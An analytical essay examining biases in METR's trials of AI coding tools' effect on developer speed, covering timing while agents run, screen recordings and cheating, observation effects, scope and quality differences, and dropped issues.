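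The active-time figure measures a real gain only if the developer has something useful to do while the agent runs. In an eight-hour day, the developer could finish 9.6 such issues without AI. Watching the agent throughout would reduce that to 7.4, and filling every wait with work on other agents' issues would raise it to 19.2. If the developer gets *u* minutes' worth of other work done during the 40-minute wait, the issue effectively costs 65 − *u* minutes, so

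S = (65 − *u*) ÷ 50 − 1.

AI neither saves nor adds time when *u* is 15. If the developer does 20 minutes of useful work during the wait, S is −10%, far from both +30% and −50%.

Forty minutes is a long time for a single run. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), which draws on developers' accounts of their own work, gives 15 to 25 minutes as examples of relatively long runs. But an issue may need several runs, with a correction after each, so the total wait can be longer.

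### Dividing an hour between two issues

Timing is even harder if the developer works on another issue from the same trial while waiting. Suppose the developer works on issue B, where AI is not allowed, while the agent works on issue A. B would also take 50 minutes without interruptions, but switching between the issues adds five minutes. The developer prompts the agent for 10 minutes, works on B for 40, reviews A for 15 and finishes B in another 15. Both issues are done after 80 minutes.

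A developer could divide this time in several defensible ways:

| Rule | Time for A (minutes) | Time for B (minutes) | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count each minute toward the issue the developer is working on | 25 | 55 | −55% |
| Do the same, but charge the five minutes lost by switching to A | 30 | 50 | −40% |
| Count the full elapsed time of each issue | 65 | 70 | −7% |
| Split the 40 minutes of the agent's run evenly | 45 | 35 | +29% |

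Without AI, the two issues would have taken 100 minutes. Using AI on A saved 20 minutes, or 40% of the time A would have needed, so counting the time lost to switching toward A gives the right answer here. But to apply that rule, the developer would have to know that B would have taken 50 minutes without the interruption, which nobody can observe. METR's instruction to report active time most naturally means counting each minute toward the issue being worked on. In this example, that exaggerates AI's benefit, because it adds the time lost to switching to B, the AI-disallowed issue.

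### How much did this matter in late 2025?

Developers in late 2025 had difficulty timing their work when they used agents. METR judged this a less severe problem than the selection of developers and issues, but still gives the unreliable times of developers who ran several agents at once as one reason not to trust the overall estimate.

METR did not report how many issues were affected, and even a small share could matter. Suppose that one in ten AI-allowed issues resembled the illustration, and that developers reported 65 minutes where 25 was the right answer. Those times would be 2.6 times too long, which would raise the average log time for AI-allowed issues by

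0.1 × log 2.6 ≈ 0.096,

or about 10% on the ordinary scale. If METR's estimate of −4% for the new developers contained this error, the true S would be −13%. If developers instead reported 25 minutes for issues on which they had watched the agent for the whole 65, the true S would be +6%.

METR's ranking is therefore plausible if few issues were affected or if errors in opposite directions largely canceled out. Neither is certain, and the problem is probably growing. METR (2026) wrote in its February progress report that many developers were using agents to work on several tasks at once, which complicates any measure based on time per task.

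### What developers do while an agent runs

Recent research on agent users suggests that METR's developers could not easily have timed themselves more accurately. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) observed 16 employees of a large technology company, who each used an ordinary agent interface for about 15 minutes. Half built small web tools and half generated videos. They had 56 waits in total, or around 14 per person per hour, with a median length of 76 seconds. A developer with waits like these would have to stop and restart a timer every few minutes to report only active time.

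The participants also did other things while they waited. They left the agent's browser tab in 26 of 56 waits and spent 35% of their waiting time in other tabs, where they answered a manager's questions, shopped for a gift or read lunch menus. Pu and colleagues point out that someone who leaves an agent running has to keep track of two things at once, because the agent may finish, stall or ask a question at any moment. In their earlier interviews with 12 daily users of agents, one said he often missed the end of a run even when he was watching for it. When this happens, elapsed time includes minutes in which neither the person nor the agent is working on the issue.

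Developers can spend a large part of a session watching an agent. For *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) recorded ten experienced developers in March 2026 as they added features to an unfamiliar application with GitHub Copilot. They divided the developers into four groups by performance and understanding, and the average share of time spent monitoring the agent ranged from about 11% to 38% between groups. Their figures imply an average of about 19% for all ten developers.

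METR's early-2025 developers spent 4% of their time waiting for AI, but they worked on familiar code with older tools, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Still, if monitoring takes 19% of the time on an AI-allowed issue, leaving it out would make an AI tool with no effect appear to reduce the time by 19%. Qiao and colleagues also warn that an open window doesn't prove the developer was paying attention, so some of the time counted as monitoring may have been daydreaming.

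Other developers start more agents to avoid waiting for one, which is mainly why participants in *ParallelPilot* (2026) ran parallel sessions. Three heavy users spent 80% to 100% of their coding time this way. Anyone timing their work would have to decide how to divide almost every minute between issues.

Some of the work of supervising agents doesn't belong to any single issue. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 developers work with agents on their own projects, then asked them to diagram how they supervised the agents. The resulting framework has seven stages and separates waiting from monitoring and reviewing. In another stage, developers turn guidance they keep repeating into reusable instructions for the agent. An hour spent on such instructions may shorten the next 20 issues. Counting the whole hour toward the current issue makes AI look slow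 on that issue, while leaving it out makes AI look faster than it is across all 20.

### Timing the person instead of the issue

A researcher can avoid dividing time between issues by adding up a person's working time over the whole day. In an exploratory analysis, METR (2026) did this with 5,305 transcripts of sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from seven of its technical staff in January 2026. It divided each day into ten-minute windows and counted every window in which the person typed at least one message. If the person was active in three sessions during the same window, METR counted ten minutes, not thirty.

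The method is simple but crude, since it counts one short message as ten minutes and ignores half an hour of reading code without typing. METR also had no AI-disallowed issues for comparison, so it asked a language model to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the same successful output. METR compared the model's estimates with human estimates on 34 examples and found that they were typically within a factor of two or three, and usually too high.

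For work done with Claude Code, the estimated time savings factor ranged from about 1.5 to 13, equivalent to an S between −33% and −92%. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound, partly because staff used AI for some tasks they would otherwise have skipped. When several staff members estimated their own savings for particular days, every estimate was lower than the one from the transcripts.

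The person with the largest time saving also ran the most agents, averaging at least 2.3 main agents at a time. The other six averaged between 1.05 and 1.52, so they mostly ran one at a time. METR concluded that trials in which developers complete issues one by one may understate what AI can do. Seven people are too few to establish this, and the extra tasks done in parallel may have been less valuable. But if parallel work causes much of the saving, timing single issues more accurately would not capture it.

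Epoch AI, a research organization, has also measured whole days of work. It used language models to estimate how long each contributor's daily output would have taken without AI. It likewise considers the result an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or something different.

### Asking people how many hours they saved

Surveys are a much cheaper way to measure time savings. *The AI Era's Lines of Code* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) analyzed one at JetBrains, which makes programming tools. In 91% of 167 evaluations, technical staff reported that a coding agent had saved them time in the past week. The median reported saving was ten hours, and the middle half of the answers ranged from five to 20.

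If someone who works 40 hours a week saves ten hours by using AI, the same work would have taken 50 hours without it, so S is −20%. The early-2025 developers gave the same figure after a trial in which AI had slowed them down. The agents at JetBrains were much newer, so the saving may well be real, but the answers aren't enough to confirm it. METR notes that surveys have generally produced larger estimates of AI's benefit than field experiments have.

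Hours saved are also harder to estimate than hours worked, because a developer can read the time worked from a clock or recording but has to imagine how long the work would have taken without AI. This is especially difficult for work the developer would not otherwise have attempted, such as a problem that one JetBrains respondent said would have taken weeks without AI.

The question about hours saved also covered only the respondent's own use of the tool. In answer to a separate question, 55% of 299 respondents said they had handled material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated. The share was 73% among team leads and 50% among other staff. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that handling this material took an average of 1.6 hours a week, about a sixth of the median saving.

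## What do screen recordings verify, and do they change how people work?

In the early-2025 trial, METR used screen recordings to check the developers' reported times, see what they spent the time on, and find out whether they used AI when they weren't supposed to. The recordings show few violations, and a rough correction for imperfect compliance raises the slowdown from 19% to between 20% and 25%. The developers knew that someone might watch the recordings, which may have changed how they worked, but it is unclear whether this raised or lowered the measured slowdown.

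### How METR labeled the recordings

Developers recorded their screens with Loom, a video tool, and gave METR a link to the recording for each issue. METR promised not to share the recordings outside the organization. It then paid people to watch some of the recordings and note what the developer was doing. These labelers had to be good programmers who had used Cursor's agent.

Labelers divided each video into stretches, with a precision of about ten seconds, and assigned each to one of 27 categories, such as reading code, running tests, writing a prompt or waiting for AI output. If a developer mixed reading and writing code, labelers chose whichever took up more than half of the stretch. METR told the labelers that it would check one submission in ten and pay a $250 bonus for accurate timing.

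The labelers could see only the screen. When nothing moved on it, they had to guess whether the developer was thinking about the code or had left the room, which were separate categories. The figures for idle time are therefore less reliable than those for prompting.

### Which recordings METR used

The labelers covered 128 recordings, totaling 143 hours. Becker and colleagues excluded recordings with cheating, broken video or a mismatch of more than 20% with the reported time, which left 74 recordings totaling 84 hours.

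At most three of the 54 exclusions were for cheating, so at least 51 of the 128 recordings (40%) were badly broken or differed substantially from the developer's report.

The labeled recordings were also unusually short, because METR started with the shorter ones to label more of them. They averaged 67 minutes, while issues in the trial averaged two hours. If each recording covers one issue, the other 118 issues averaged about three hours. Longer issues may involve more waiting for AI. One developer said AI took a couple of minutes to generate code for larger refactorings (reorganizations of existing code).

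Many developers also didn't record small edits after review, so the labels miss some of the work of fixing AI-written code. The 20% rule probably removed sessions with long interruptions. If a developer worked for 90 minutes and left the recorder on during a 30-minute lunch, METR would exclude the two-hour recording. The labels therefore probably understate how much time developers spent waiting, cleaning up and sitting idle across the whole trial.

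### What developers spent their time on

When AI was allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and reading or searching for information. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it, plus some time writing prompts. They were also idle for a somewhat larger share of the time.

Spending a smaller share of the time writing code doesn't always mean spending fewer minutes on it, because AI-allowed issues took longer. Suppose a developer spends 40 of 100 minutes writing code without AI. If the issue takes 119 minutes with AI and the share falls to 35%, the developer still spends about 42 minutes writing code. The share would have to fall below 34% for AI to save any time on writing code.

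The 9% probably understates the time developers lost to unreliable AI output. If a developer spends 20 minutes tracking down a bug that AI introduced, a labeler may reasonably record the time as testing or debugging. The 9% also excludes time spent prompting and waiting for a suggestion that the developer then rejects. In the exit survey, 75% of developers said they typically read every line of the AI-generated code they used, and 56% said they usually made major changes to it.

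The recordings also make it unlikely that outdated models caused the slowdown. Developers used Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 34% of the AI-allowed recordings that METR kept, its "thinking" mode in 25%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 23%.

### Did developers follow the rules?

On AI-disallowed issues, developers could not use chatbots, agents or autocomplete based on a language model. They could still use search engines, even though some use AI internally.

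Labelers found AI use in three of 54 AI-disallowed recordings, or just under 6%, and at least one case seemed accidental. With so few recordings, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 15%. The rate may have been higher on long issues, which METR labeled less often, because a developer stuck for two hours has more reason to ask AI for help. The recordings also wouldn't show a developer asking AI a question on a phone.

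METR removed one more developer for widespread cheating in the first set of issues. It paid them in full and excluded their issues from both conditions. This doesn't unbalance the comparison among the remaining developers, but the removed developer may have particularly valued AI.

To avoid using AI by accident, some developers worked in Cursor only when AI was allowed and otherwise used VS Code, the very similar editor that Cursor is based on. Others switched between quite different editors, so unfamiliarity with Cursor could have slowed them down when AI was allowed. But when Becker and colleagues looked only at developers who used comparable editors in both conditions, they still found a slowdown of 24%.

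Developers did not always use AI when they were allowed to. They prompted no AI model in 16.4% of the 44 AI-allowed recordings that METR kept. That percentage can't be exact, because seven of 44 is 15.9% and eight is 18.2%. Becker and colleagues reported it in both the first version of their paper and the revision, but the error is too small to matter here. The 54 AI-disallowed recordings include some that METR later excluded. Developers were free to work without AI on AI-allowed issues, but their doing so affects how to interpret S.

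### Correcting for compliance

METR's S measures the effect of allowing AI. If developers use AI on only some of the issues where it is allowed, and occasionally on issues where it is not, the effect of using it is larger than S.

Suppose that using AI adds the same amount, c, to the log time of any issue. Developers used AI on 83.6% of AI-allowed issues and 5.6% of AI-disallowed ones, so AI adds 0.836c to the average log time in the first group and 0.056c in the second. The trial measures the difference, which is 0.174 on the log scale. Therefore

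c = 0.174 ÷ (0.836 − 0.056) ≈ 0.223,

and exp(0.223) − 1 gives a slowdown of about 25%. The same calculation turns the 95% interval into +3% to +52%. The correction stretches the estimate and the interval together, so it does not make the evidence for a slowdown any stronger.

The 25% is only a rough guide, partly because the 16.4% doesn't account for autocomplete. Developers used AI autocomplete on the vast majority of AI-allowed issues, presumably including many where they wrote no prompt. If autocomplete counts as AI use, they used AI on nearly every AI-allowed issue, and the corrected slowdown is only about 20%.

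Developers also chose when to use AI, so the corrected figure applies to the issues on which they wanted to use it and is weak evidence about the rest. If they skipped AI where they expected it to be useless, requiring them to use it on every issue might have slowed them down even more.

Estimating the effect of allowing AI requires correcting only for cheating, meaning the use of AI on AI-disallowed issues. This correction also gives a slowdown of about 20%. Even if developers had cheated on 15% of those issues, the estimated slowdown would be about 24%.

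These corrections assume that AI slowed developers as much on the issues where they cheated as on the others. But developers may cheat mainly when they are stuck and AI can help. Suppose AI halved the time on the 5.6% of AI-disallowed issues where they used it. Without the cheating, typical AI-disallowed times would have been about 4% longer, and the slowdown would have been 14.5% instead of 19%. Cheating of this kind could explain part of the slowdown, but not most of it.

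METR does not mention screen recordings or report a cheating rate in its account of the late-2025 trial. Developers had become more reluctant to work without AI by then, so they were probably more tempted to cheat. Still, cheating on randomly chosen issues would hide little of a large speedup. If AI really cut times by 40%, developers would have had to use it on 92% of AI-disallowed issues to bring the measured effect down to −4%. Cheating could hide more if developers did it mainly on the issues where AI saves the most time.

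### Does recording make people more focused?

The jsdom maintainer later wrote that being recorded guaranteed staying "on" and mostly undistracted during the work, because someone was always watching. If recording speeds up work by the same percentage in both conditions, it cancels out of S, just as equal slack does. It biases S if it reduces distraction more in one condition than in the other.

Suppose AI has no effect, each issue takes 100 minutes of work, and an unobserved developer spends another ten minutes on distractions and includes them in the reported time.

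| Distraction that recording removes | AI-allowed time (minutes) | AI-disallowed time (minutes) | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 110 | 110 | 0% |
| All of it | 100 | 100 | 0% |
| Only on AI-disallowed issues | 110 | 100 | +10% |
| Only on AI-allowed issues | 100 | 110 | −9% |

To produce the whole 19% slowdown this way, recording would have had to cut the time spent on AI-disallowed issues by 16% and leave the time on AI-allowed issues unchanged. That difference seems too large to be plausible, though a smaller one could still have affected the result.

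Recording could bias the result in either direction. Being recorded may keep developers off social media while they write code themselves, but waiting for AI gives them an excuse to look at something else. Quentin Anthony, another participant, thought that people spend 30 minutes scrolling while waiting for a 30-second response, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?*. If recording prevented distraction only during ordinary coding, the trial exaggerated the slowdown. The labels on the recordings fit this explanation, since developers were idle for a larger share of the time on AI-allowed issues. The jsdom maintainer also described the AI-disallowed work in particular as coding without distractions.

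A third participant, Ruby, had the opposite experience. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, Ruby recalled often losing the time AI saved by looking at social media for much longer than a prompt took to run. Ruby did this much less during the trial because of being "more conscientious". For someone like Ruby, taking part mainly reduces distraction on AI-allowed issues, so the trial makes AI look better than it is in ordinary use.

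Whether to count the time developers lose to social media while they wait also depends on the purpose of the measurement. An employer who wants to know how AI affects a normal working day should include it, but someone comparing tools for developers who stay focused should leave it out.

### Evidence from other research

Researchers often call changes in behavior under observation the Hawthorne effect, after studies at a telephone factory near Chicago between 1924 and 1933. Output rose there among a group of workers whom managers supervised closely for research. McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne (2014), in *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect*, examined 19 later studies designed to look for such effects. Twelve found some statistically significant evidence, but the studies differed so much that the reviewers concluded there is no single Hawthorne effect.

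Eight of the studies tested whether being observed or knowing about a study changed how likely people were to do a particular thing. Their combined odds ratio was 1.21, with a 95% interval from 1.03 to 1.41. If half of people would do something when unobserved, this ratio implies about 55% would do it when observed.

The results varied widely. In one study, clinicians in intensive care units used antiseptic hand rub on 45% of the occasions that called for it when they knew researchers were watching, and 29% when they didn't. In another, obstetricians who knew their accuracy was being studied were no better at estimating babies' weights before birth.

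One possible explanation is that observation affects effort more than skill. If so, recording might do more to keep programmers off social media, which takes effort, like using hand rub, than to help them find bugs, which takes skill, like estimating a baby's weight. This is speculative, and the odds ratio doesn't measure how many minutes recording saves. All but one of the 19 studies were in health research, and none timed programmers.

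Observation may also have less effect as people get used to it. In one study that McCambridge and colleagues include, patients rated clinicians' care 13% higher when researchers were watching, but the ratings returned to their earlier level after 10 to 15 consultations. METR's developers worked for an average of 31 hours each, which was long enough to stop thinking about the recorder. If they did, their later issues may have taken longer. This would not by itself bias S, because METR assigned both early and late issues at random.

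*Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care* (Berkhout, Berbra and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial of posters and pamphlets that encouraged flu vaccination. Vaccination rose both in the group that received them and in the group that didn't, although public health data showed a decline. Whether taking part in the trial or something else caused the rise, even a large effect doesn't bias the comparison between groups if it is equal in both.

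METR's developers knew the condition of every issue, so the effects on the two conditions are less certain to be equal. *Interpreting Null Findings from Trials of Alcohol Brief Interventions* notes that participants assigned to the control group may feel disappointed or resentful. A developer who had hoped to use AI might put less effort into an AI-disallowed issue, which would make AI look better than it is. This risk was probably greater in late 2025, when more developers disliked working without AI.

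METR could test for an effect of recording by turning the recorder off for a randomly chosen half of the issues, but detecting a small effect would require a much larger trial. With 246 issues, the difference in S between the halves would have a standard error of about 0.16 on the log scale, so recording would have to change the ratio of AI-allowed to AI-disallowed times by about 36% for the difference to be statistically significant. METR would need about 10,000 issues for a 5% change to be significant.

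### Did the trial make developers overuse AI?

Besides hourly pay, several features of the trial may explain why some developers felt it had led them to overuse AI. METR supplied the developers with Cursor and trained them to use its agent. It also asked them for notes on each issue, and said the most important thing to record was which AI models they used and where.

METR also used the recordings to coach developers. When it saw an easy improvement, it sometimes emailed advice, such as a reminder to point the agent to the relevant files. Better prompting speeds up only the issues on which developers use AI, so the coaching would have made AI look more helpful than it is for developers without coaching. Any advice that encouraged developers to use AI where it doesn't help would have made AI look less helpful.

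As a rough calculation, suppose developers would normally use AI on 60% of AI-allowed issues but used it on 84% because of the trial. If every use slowed them equally, and we ignore cheating, S would have been about +13% with normal use instead of +19%. For the extra use to explain the entire slowdown, AI would have had to more than double the time spent on each additional issue and have no effect on the others.

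The slowdown was not clearly larger among developers who reported using AI more than normal. This suggests that overuse prompted by the trial was not the main cause, although the comparison relies on small groups and on the developers' own judgment of what was normal.

Developers may also overuse AI outside a trial. Codelike's *Is AI Slowing Us Down?* reports Anthony's suggestion that people can end up working in the way they enjoy most instead of the way that solves the problem fastest. Such overuse is part of AI's real effect, as is slacking that would happen without METR's pay.

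## Is a finished issue the same amount of work in both conditions?

Time per issue measures productivity only if a finished issue represents the same work with and without AI. Defining issues before assignment does not guarantee this, because a short description leaves room for more tests, fuller documentation or an extra feature. AI will look slower than it is if developers do more on AI-allowed issues, and faster than it is if they lower their standards on those issues.

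### Who decides when an issue is finished

METR's instructions counted an issue as finished when the change was ready to merge. In practice, the developer decides when to submit the change and the reviewer decides whether to accept it, but neither decision sets the amount of work. A five-line bug fix may be ready to merge on its own, and so may the same fix with ten new tests and a rewritten help page.

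Extra work on AI-allowed issues affects S in the same way as unequal slack, except that the project benefits from the time spent. In an invented example, an issue takes 100 minutes without AI and 80 with it. Because tests are quicker to write with AI, the developer adds some that take 40 minutes and would have taken 50 by hand. The trial records 120 minutes with AI against 100 without, a 20% slowdown, although all the work done in those 120 minutes would have taken 150 without AI.

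### More code on AI-allowed issues

Becker and colleagues found that developers wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour when AI was allowed. They used the forecast without AI, so the figure allows for differences in the size of the issues. If lines of code measured work, the time per unit of work would have changed by

1.19 ÷ 1.47 − 1 ≈ −19%,

which is almost exactly the speedup that the developers believed they had experienced.

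The figure is too uncertain to support that conclusion. Its p-value is 0.16, so chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in six. That p-value implies a 95% interval, calculated on the log scale, from roughly 14% less code to 150% more. Lines of code are also a poor measure of work, because AI-written code may be wordier and automated systems can generate whole files. Becker and colleagues could not separate those files from code developers wrote themselves or with AI.

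In interviews, developers gave mixed accounts of whether AI led them to do more work. One, who already knew how the changes should be made, said that "the scope is not variable". Another said they would probably not have put so much effort into the project's Python tooling without AI, and a third made some tedious changes only because AI was available. The interviewers had planned to ask whether AI had pushed developers "to go bigger", and that question may have encouraged some to agree.

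### Did extra work cause the slowdown?

After the trial, METR asked developers whether their issues had tended to grow when AI was allowed. AI slowed the developers who reported growth less than it slowed the others, the opposite of what we would expect if growth caused the slowdown. Growth also doesn't easily explain why the developers who reported none took longer with AI, since by their own account they did the same work in both conditions.

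This is weak evidence, partly because it splits only 16 developers into two groups and relies on their own impressions of what counts as growth. The comparison also isn't random. Developers may expand their issues *because* AI is working well for them, as in this illustration:

| Developers | Time without AI (minutes) | Time with AI, same work (minutes) | Time with AI, as recorded (minutes) | Measured S |
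|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half who find AI helpful and add a quarter more work | 100 | 80 | 100 | 0% |
| Half who find AI unhelpful and add nothing | 100 | 120 | 120 | +20% |

The average recorded time with AI is 110 minutes, and it would be 100 without the extra work, so scope growth accounts for the entire average slowdown of 10%. The comparison between the groups seems to rule this out, because the developers who expanded their issues have the smaller slowdown, as in METR's data.

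Scope growth could well have added a few percentage points to METR's estimate. It would explain the whole estimate only if developers had done 19% more work on AI-allowed issues on average. If only half of the developers expanded their issues, that half would have had to do about 40% more work.

### Quality under strict review

AI could also lead developers to submit worse code. Reviewers would then ask for more changes, and the trial would count the time spent making them. AI-allowed issues needed more work after review, an average of 15 minutes compared with 9 in the other condition, but the difference was not statistically significant. METR told developers to enter zero when a reviewer simply approved the change, so a few long revisions can move these averages. For issues still awaiting review when the trial ended, METR used the average for that issue's condition.

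Even if the six-minute difference is real, it explains little of the slowdown. Subtracting the work after review from the average times leaves about 120 minutes with AI allowed and 92 without it, so the unadjusted slowdown falls only from 34% to 30%.

Becker and colleagues also judged the pull requests to be of similar quality in both conditions, and all the developers said that they typically submit only high-quality ones. Most maintainers would say this about their own work, so the projects' strict review is better evidence. According to one project's guidelines, its process ensures that contributions "meet a certain quality threshold". But two changes can both meet that minimum even if one is better tested and easier to maintain, and the recorded time doesn't include fixing a flaw that appears six months later.

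The strictness of review matters because AI often left work unfinished. In preliminary tests by METR, agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core code for an issue from the trial's repositories without help, but they typically left out important documentation or tests, or broke the project's style rules. Under strict review, a developer has to fix these problems, and that time counts toward the issue. If review is lax, the developer can skip those fixes, which makes AI look faster.

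Code review can become lax as AI use grows. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company where AI-authored changes rose to about 90% of all pull requests. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Developers later reversed merged changes at a steady rate, so quality did not obviously collapse. But researchers running a trial there could not infer good code from short revisions, because reviewers were asking for less.

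### Differing quality in late 2025

In the late-2025 trial, some developers told METR that their finished work differed between the conditions, both in the quality of the code and in how much documentation or testing they chose to do. METR judged this less serious than the selection of developers and issues, but did not report the size or direction of the difference.

Whether AI-allowed issues contain more or less work matters when the estimated effect is small. The new developers' S of −4% would become −9% for equal work if their AI-allowed issues contained 5% more work, and +1% if they contained 5% less. What counted as "finished" probably also varied more than in the first trial, because some of the new repositories were smaller and less mature, and such projects tend to have looser review.

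Before assigning each issue to a condition, METR could reduce this uncertainty by asking developers to list the tests and documentation the issue needs. Programmers who don't know the condition could then grade the finished pull requests. This would be laborious, but it would at least show which condition produced better work.

### Time saved and value gained

Even when the times are accurate and the work is of equal quality, the time saved can differ from the value gained if developers attempt different kinds of tasks because they have agents, as some did in late 2025.

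METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) gives the example of an engineer who divides an eight-hour day equally between documents and pull requests. Each takes an hour without AI. AI halves the time for a pull request and doesn't help with documents, so the engineer goes from four of each per day to four documents and eight pull requests. There are two ways to calculate the time saved:

- The old day's work took eight hours and would now take six, so S is −25%.
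- The new day's work takes eight hours and would have taken 12 without AI, so S is −33%.

The gain in value lies between the two estimates. The first leaves out the benefit of switching to work that has become faster. The second counts each extra pull request as worth the full hour it would once have taken, although the engineer didn't think it was worth an hour then. If value is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests, it rises by 41%, equivalent to an S of −29%.

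The gap between speedup and value widens as AI improves. Suppose a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. The engineer's new work would then have taken three times as long without AI, but value rises only 2.2 times. The engineer could still truthfully report a threefold speedup. The answers to METR's May survey fit this pattern.

METR calls something a "Cadillac task" if a person does it only because AI has made it quick, and it adds much less value than the time saved would suggest. An example might be an interactive dashboard that a researcher would never have built by hand. The ranking of the three measures also assumes that people know how much AI helps with each task. The developers in the early-2025 study misjudged this, so they could easily have shifted toward the wrong work.

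Issues in METR's trials fall between the old work and the new. A developer who submits an issue has a 50% chance of doing it with AI. If it takes one hour with AI and five without, the expected time is three hours. Leaving pay aside, a developer who thinks the issue is worth two hours of work would do it with AI outside the trial, but would not submit it. One who thinks it is worth four would submit it, even though it was not worth doing before AI. The measured S is therefore not clearly a lower or upper bound on the gain in value, and METR acknowledges that this makes both trials harder to interpret.

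### Counting output instead

Researchers who count output don't have to ask anyone to give up AI, and their counts include work that developers would not have attempted without it. But AI can change the size of each unit they count.

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, the average developer was submitting 44.3 a month, up from 21.2. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61, which suggests that developers were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces. The number of new features and bug fixes rose too. He and colleagues concluded that developers had not simply gamed the target, though they could not show how valuable the added code was. Larger changes might contain more useful work or just wordier code, and some of the bug fixes might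 have repaired faults in code that AI had written.

Other researchers have compared coding activity with software that reaches users. Chen and Stratton counted the issues and larger projects that firms completed. They counted an issue only once its code was in use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and counted releases, the numbered versions of a program that a project publishes. The table shows the estimated changes after the adoption of AI agents. Demirer and colleagues' figures are for agents that work alongside the developer.

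| Measure | Chen and Stratton (firms) | Demirer and colleagues (individual developers) |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +741% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +65% |
| Delivered software | No significant rise; gains above 12% ruled out | +20% (releases) |

The columns differ so much partly because a firm that adopts agents still has employees who rarely use them. But in both columns, the gain is smaller for measures closer to the finished product. Demirer and colleagues also found more new apps in major app stores, but no increase in the total use of new apps during their first three months.

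Neither team assigned AI at random, and the units of delivered software they counted could also change in size. If each release now contains more features, a 20% rise in releases understates the gain. Chen and Stratton addressed this problem by using machine learning to predict how long each issue would take an engineer, and found no sign that issues had grown. A prediction based on an issue's description could still miss extra work that developers added later, as METR's forecasts would.

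Defining the issues in advance protects METR from the inflation at the top of the table. A developer who writes eight times as much code for the same bug fix gets no credit for the extra code. But because METR counts only the author's time, it can miss a bottleneck in code review. Suppose a team writes 100 changes a week and can review at most 105. If AI cuts the authors' time per change by 20%, they can write 125. A trial would correctly report an S of −20%, but the team would deliver only 5% more software until it could review faster.

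## What happens when assigned issues are dropped or left unfinished?

Random assignment makes the two groups of issues comparable at the start, but METR compares only the issues that developers finished. If developers give up on hard issues more often when they can't use AI, the remaining AI-disallowed issues will be easier on average, and working with AI will look slower than it is. Issues that developers withhold before assignment don't cause this imbalance, because they are missing from both groups.

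In the early-2025 trial, developers left 13 assigned issues undone and deliberately dropped another 24. This dropout probably changed the estimate by only a few percentage points. But Becker and colleagues do not report how many of the 24 were AI-disallowed, and in the worst case dropout could account for the whole slowdown.

### How dropout can create a slowdown

Suppose AI has no effect, and each condition has 100 issues that developers forecast at 100 minutes. In each condition, 90 issues take 100 minutes and 10 take 300, so both averages are 120 minutes and S is zero. If developers finish the ten long issues when AI is allowed but abandon them when it isn't, the AI-disallowed average falls to 100 minutes and S is +20%. This false slowdown is as large as the one METR measured, even though only one in ten AI-disallowed issues is missing.

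METR's regression would reduce this error but not remove it. Because it averages logarithms, the ten long issues would raise the AI-allowed average by 0.1 × log 3, or about 0.11, and S would be +12%. Adjusting for forecasts helps only when developers abandon issues they had expected to be long, but here the long issues had the same forecasts as the others.

Dropped issues can also bias the result in the other direction, making AI look faster than it is. A developer who loses an hour to a failed attempt with AI may abandon the issue instead of starting again by hand, and the comparison then loses a long AI-allowed issue. Dropout unrelated to how long an issue would have taken only adds noise.

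### What went missing in early 2025

Becker and colleagues anticipated this problem and had developers commit to finishing every issue once METR had assigned it. But the developers did not work on these projects full-time, and three of them left a total of seven AI-disallowed issues unfinished, while four left a total of six AI-allowed issues unfinished. Excluding issues that were deliberately dropped, developers finished 136 of 142 AI-allowed issues (95.8%) and 110 of 117 AI-disallowed issues (94.0%).

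Developers deliberately dropped 24 issues. Eleven turned out to be too hard, five were no longer relevant by the time the developer got to them, three had been done by someone else, and five were dropped for other reasons.

The 11 hard issues are the most worrying, because whether an issue is too hard can depend on the tools available. Issues can also lapse more often in one condition, for instance if developers put off their AI-disallowed work until the project has moved on. But a lapsed issue isn't necessarily long, so losing it should have little effect on S.

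Besides the developer who had cheated widely, METR excluded two whose repositories had paused development indefinitely. Their issues are missing from both conditions, so excluding them doesn't cause the same imbalance.

A few finished issues may be missing too. The jsdom maintainer's public list has nine AI-allowed and ten AI-disallowed issues, all with pull requests, but METR counts eight and nine for that project. The reason is unclear, but losing one issue from each condition would make little difference.

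### METR's checks

Becker and colleagues repeated their analysis without the developers who had left issues undone:

| Developers excluded | Estimated S |
|---|---|
| None | +19% |
| Those with undone AI-disallowed issues | +42% |
| Those with undone AI-allowed issues | +21% |
| Those with any undone issues | +21% |

Excluding the three developers responsible for the missing AI-disallowed issues more than doubled the slowdown, when it should have reduced it if those missing issues had created the slowdown. Those three must therefore have looked much faster with AI than the others did. Even if they were the three busiest developers in the trial, with 73 of the 246 issues, their S would have to be about −22%. Perhaps the developers who benefit most from AI are also the least willing to finish work without it, but with only three people this could easily be chance.

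The analysis without undone issues is the most direct check, but it covers only 9 to 12 developers. If they completed 70% of the issues, the interval around the +21% estimate would run from about +1% to +46%. This check makes it unlikely that undone issues caused most of the slowdown, but it can't detect a bias of a few percentage points. It also doesn't address deliberately dropped issues, because Becker and colleagues counted those separately.

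For the issues that developers dropped deliberately, METR relied on the developers' explanations and its own review. Developers confirmed that they had not given these issues lower priority because of the AI condition. This is good evidence that they didn't skip work they disliked doing without AI, but it is less convincing for the 11 hard issues, because a developer who gives up on an issue without AI doesn't know whether they would have persisted with it.

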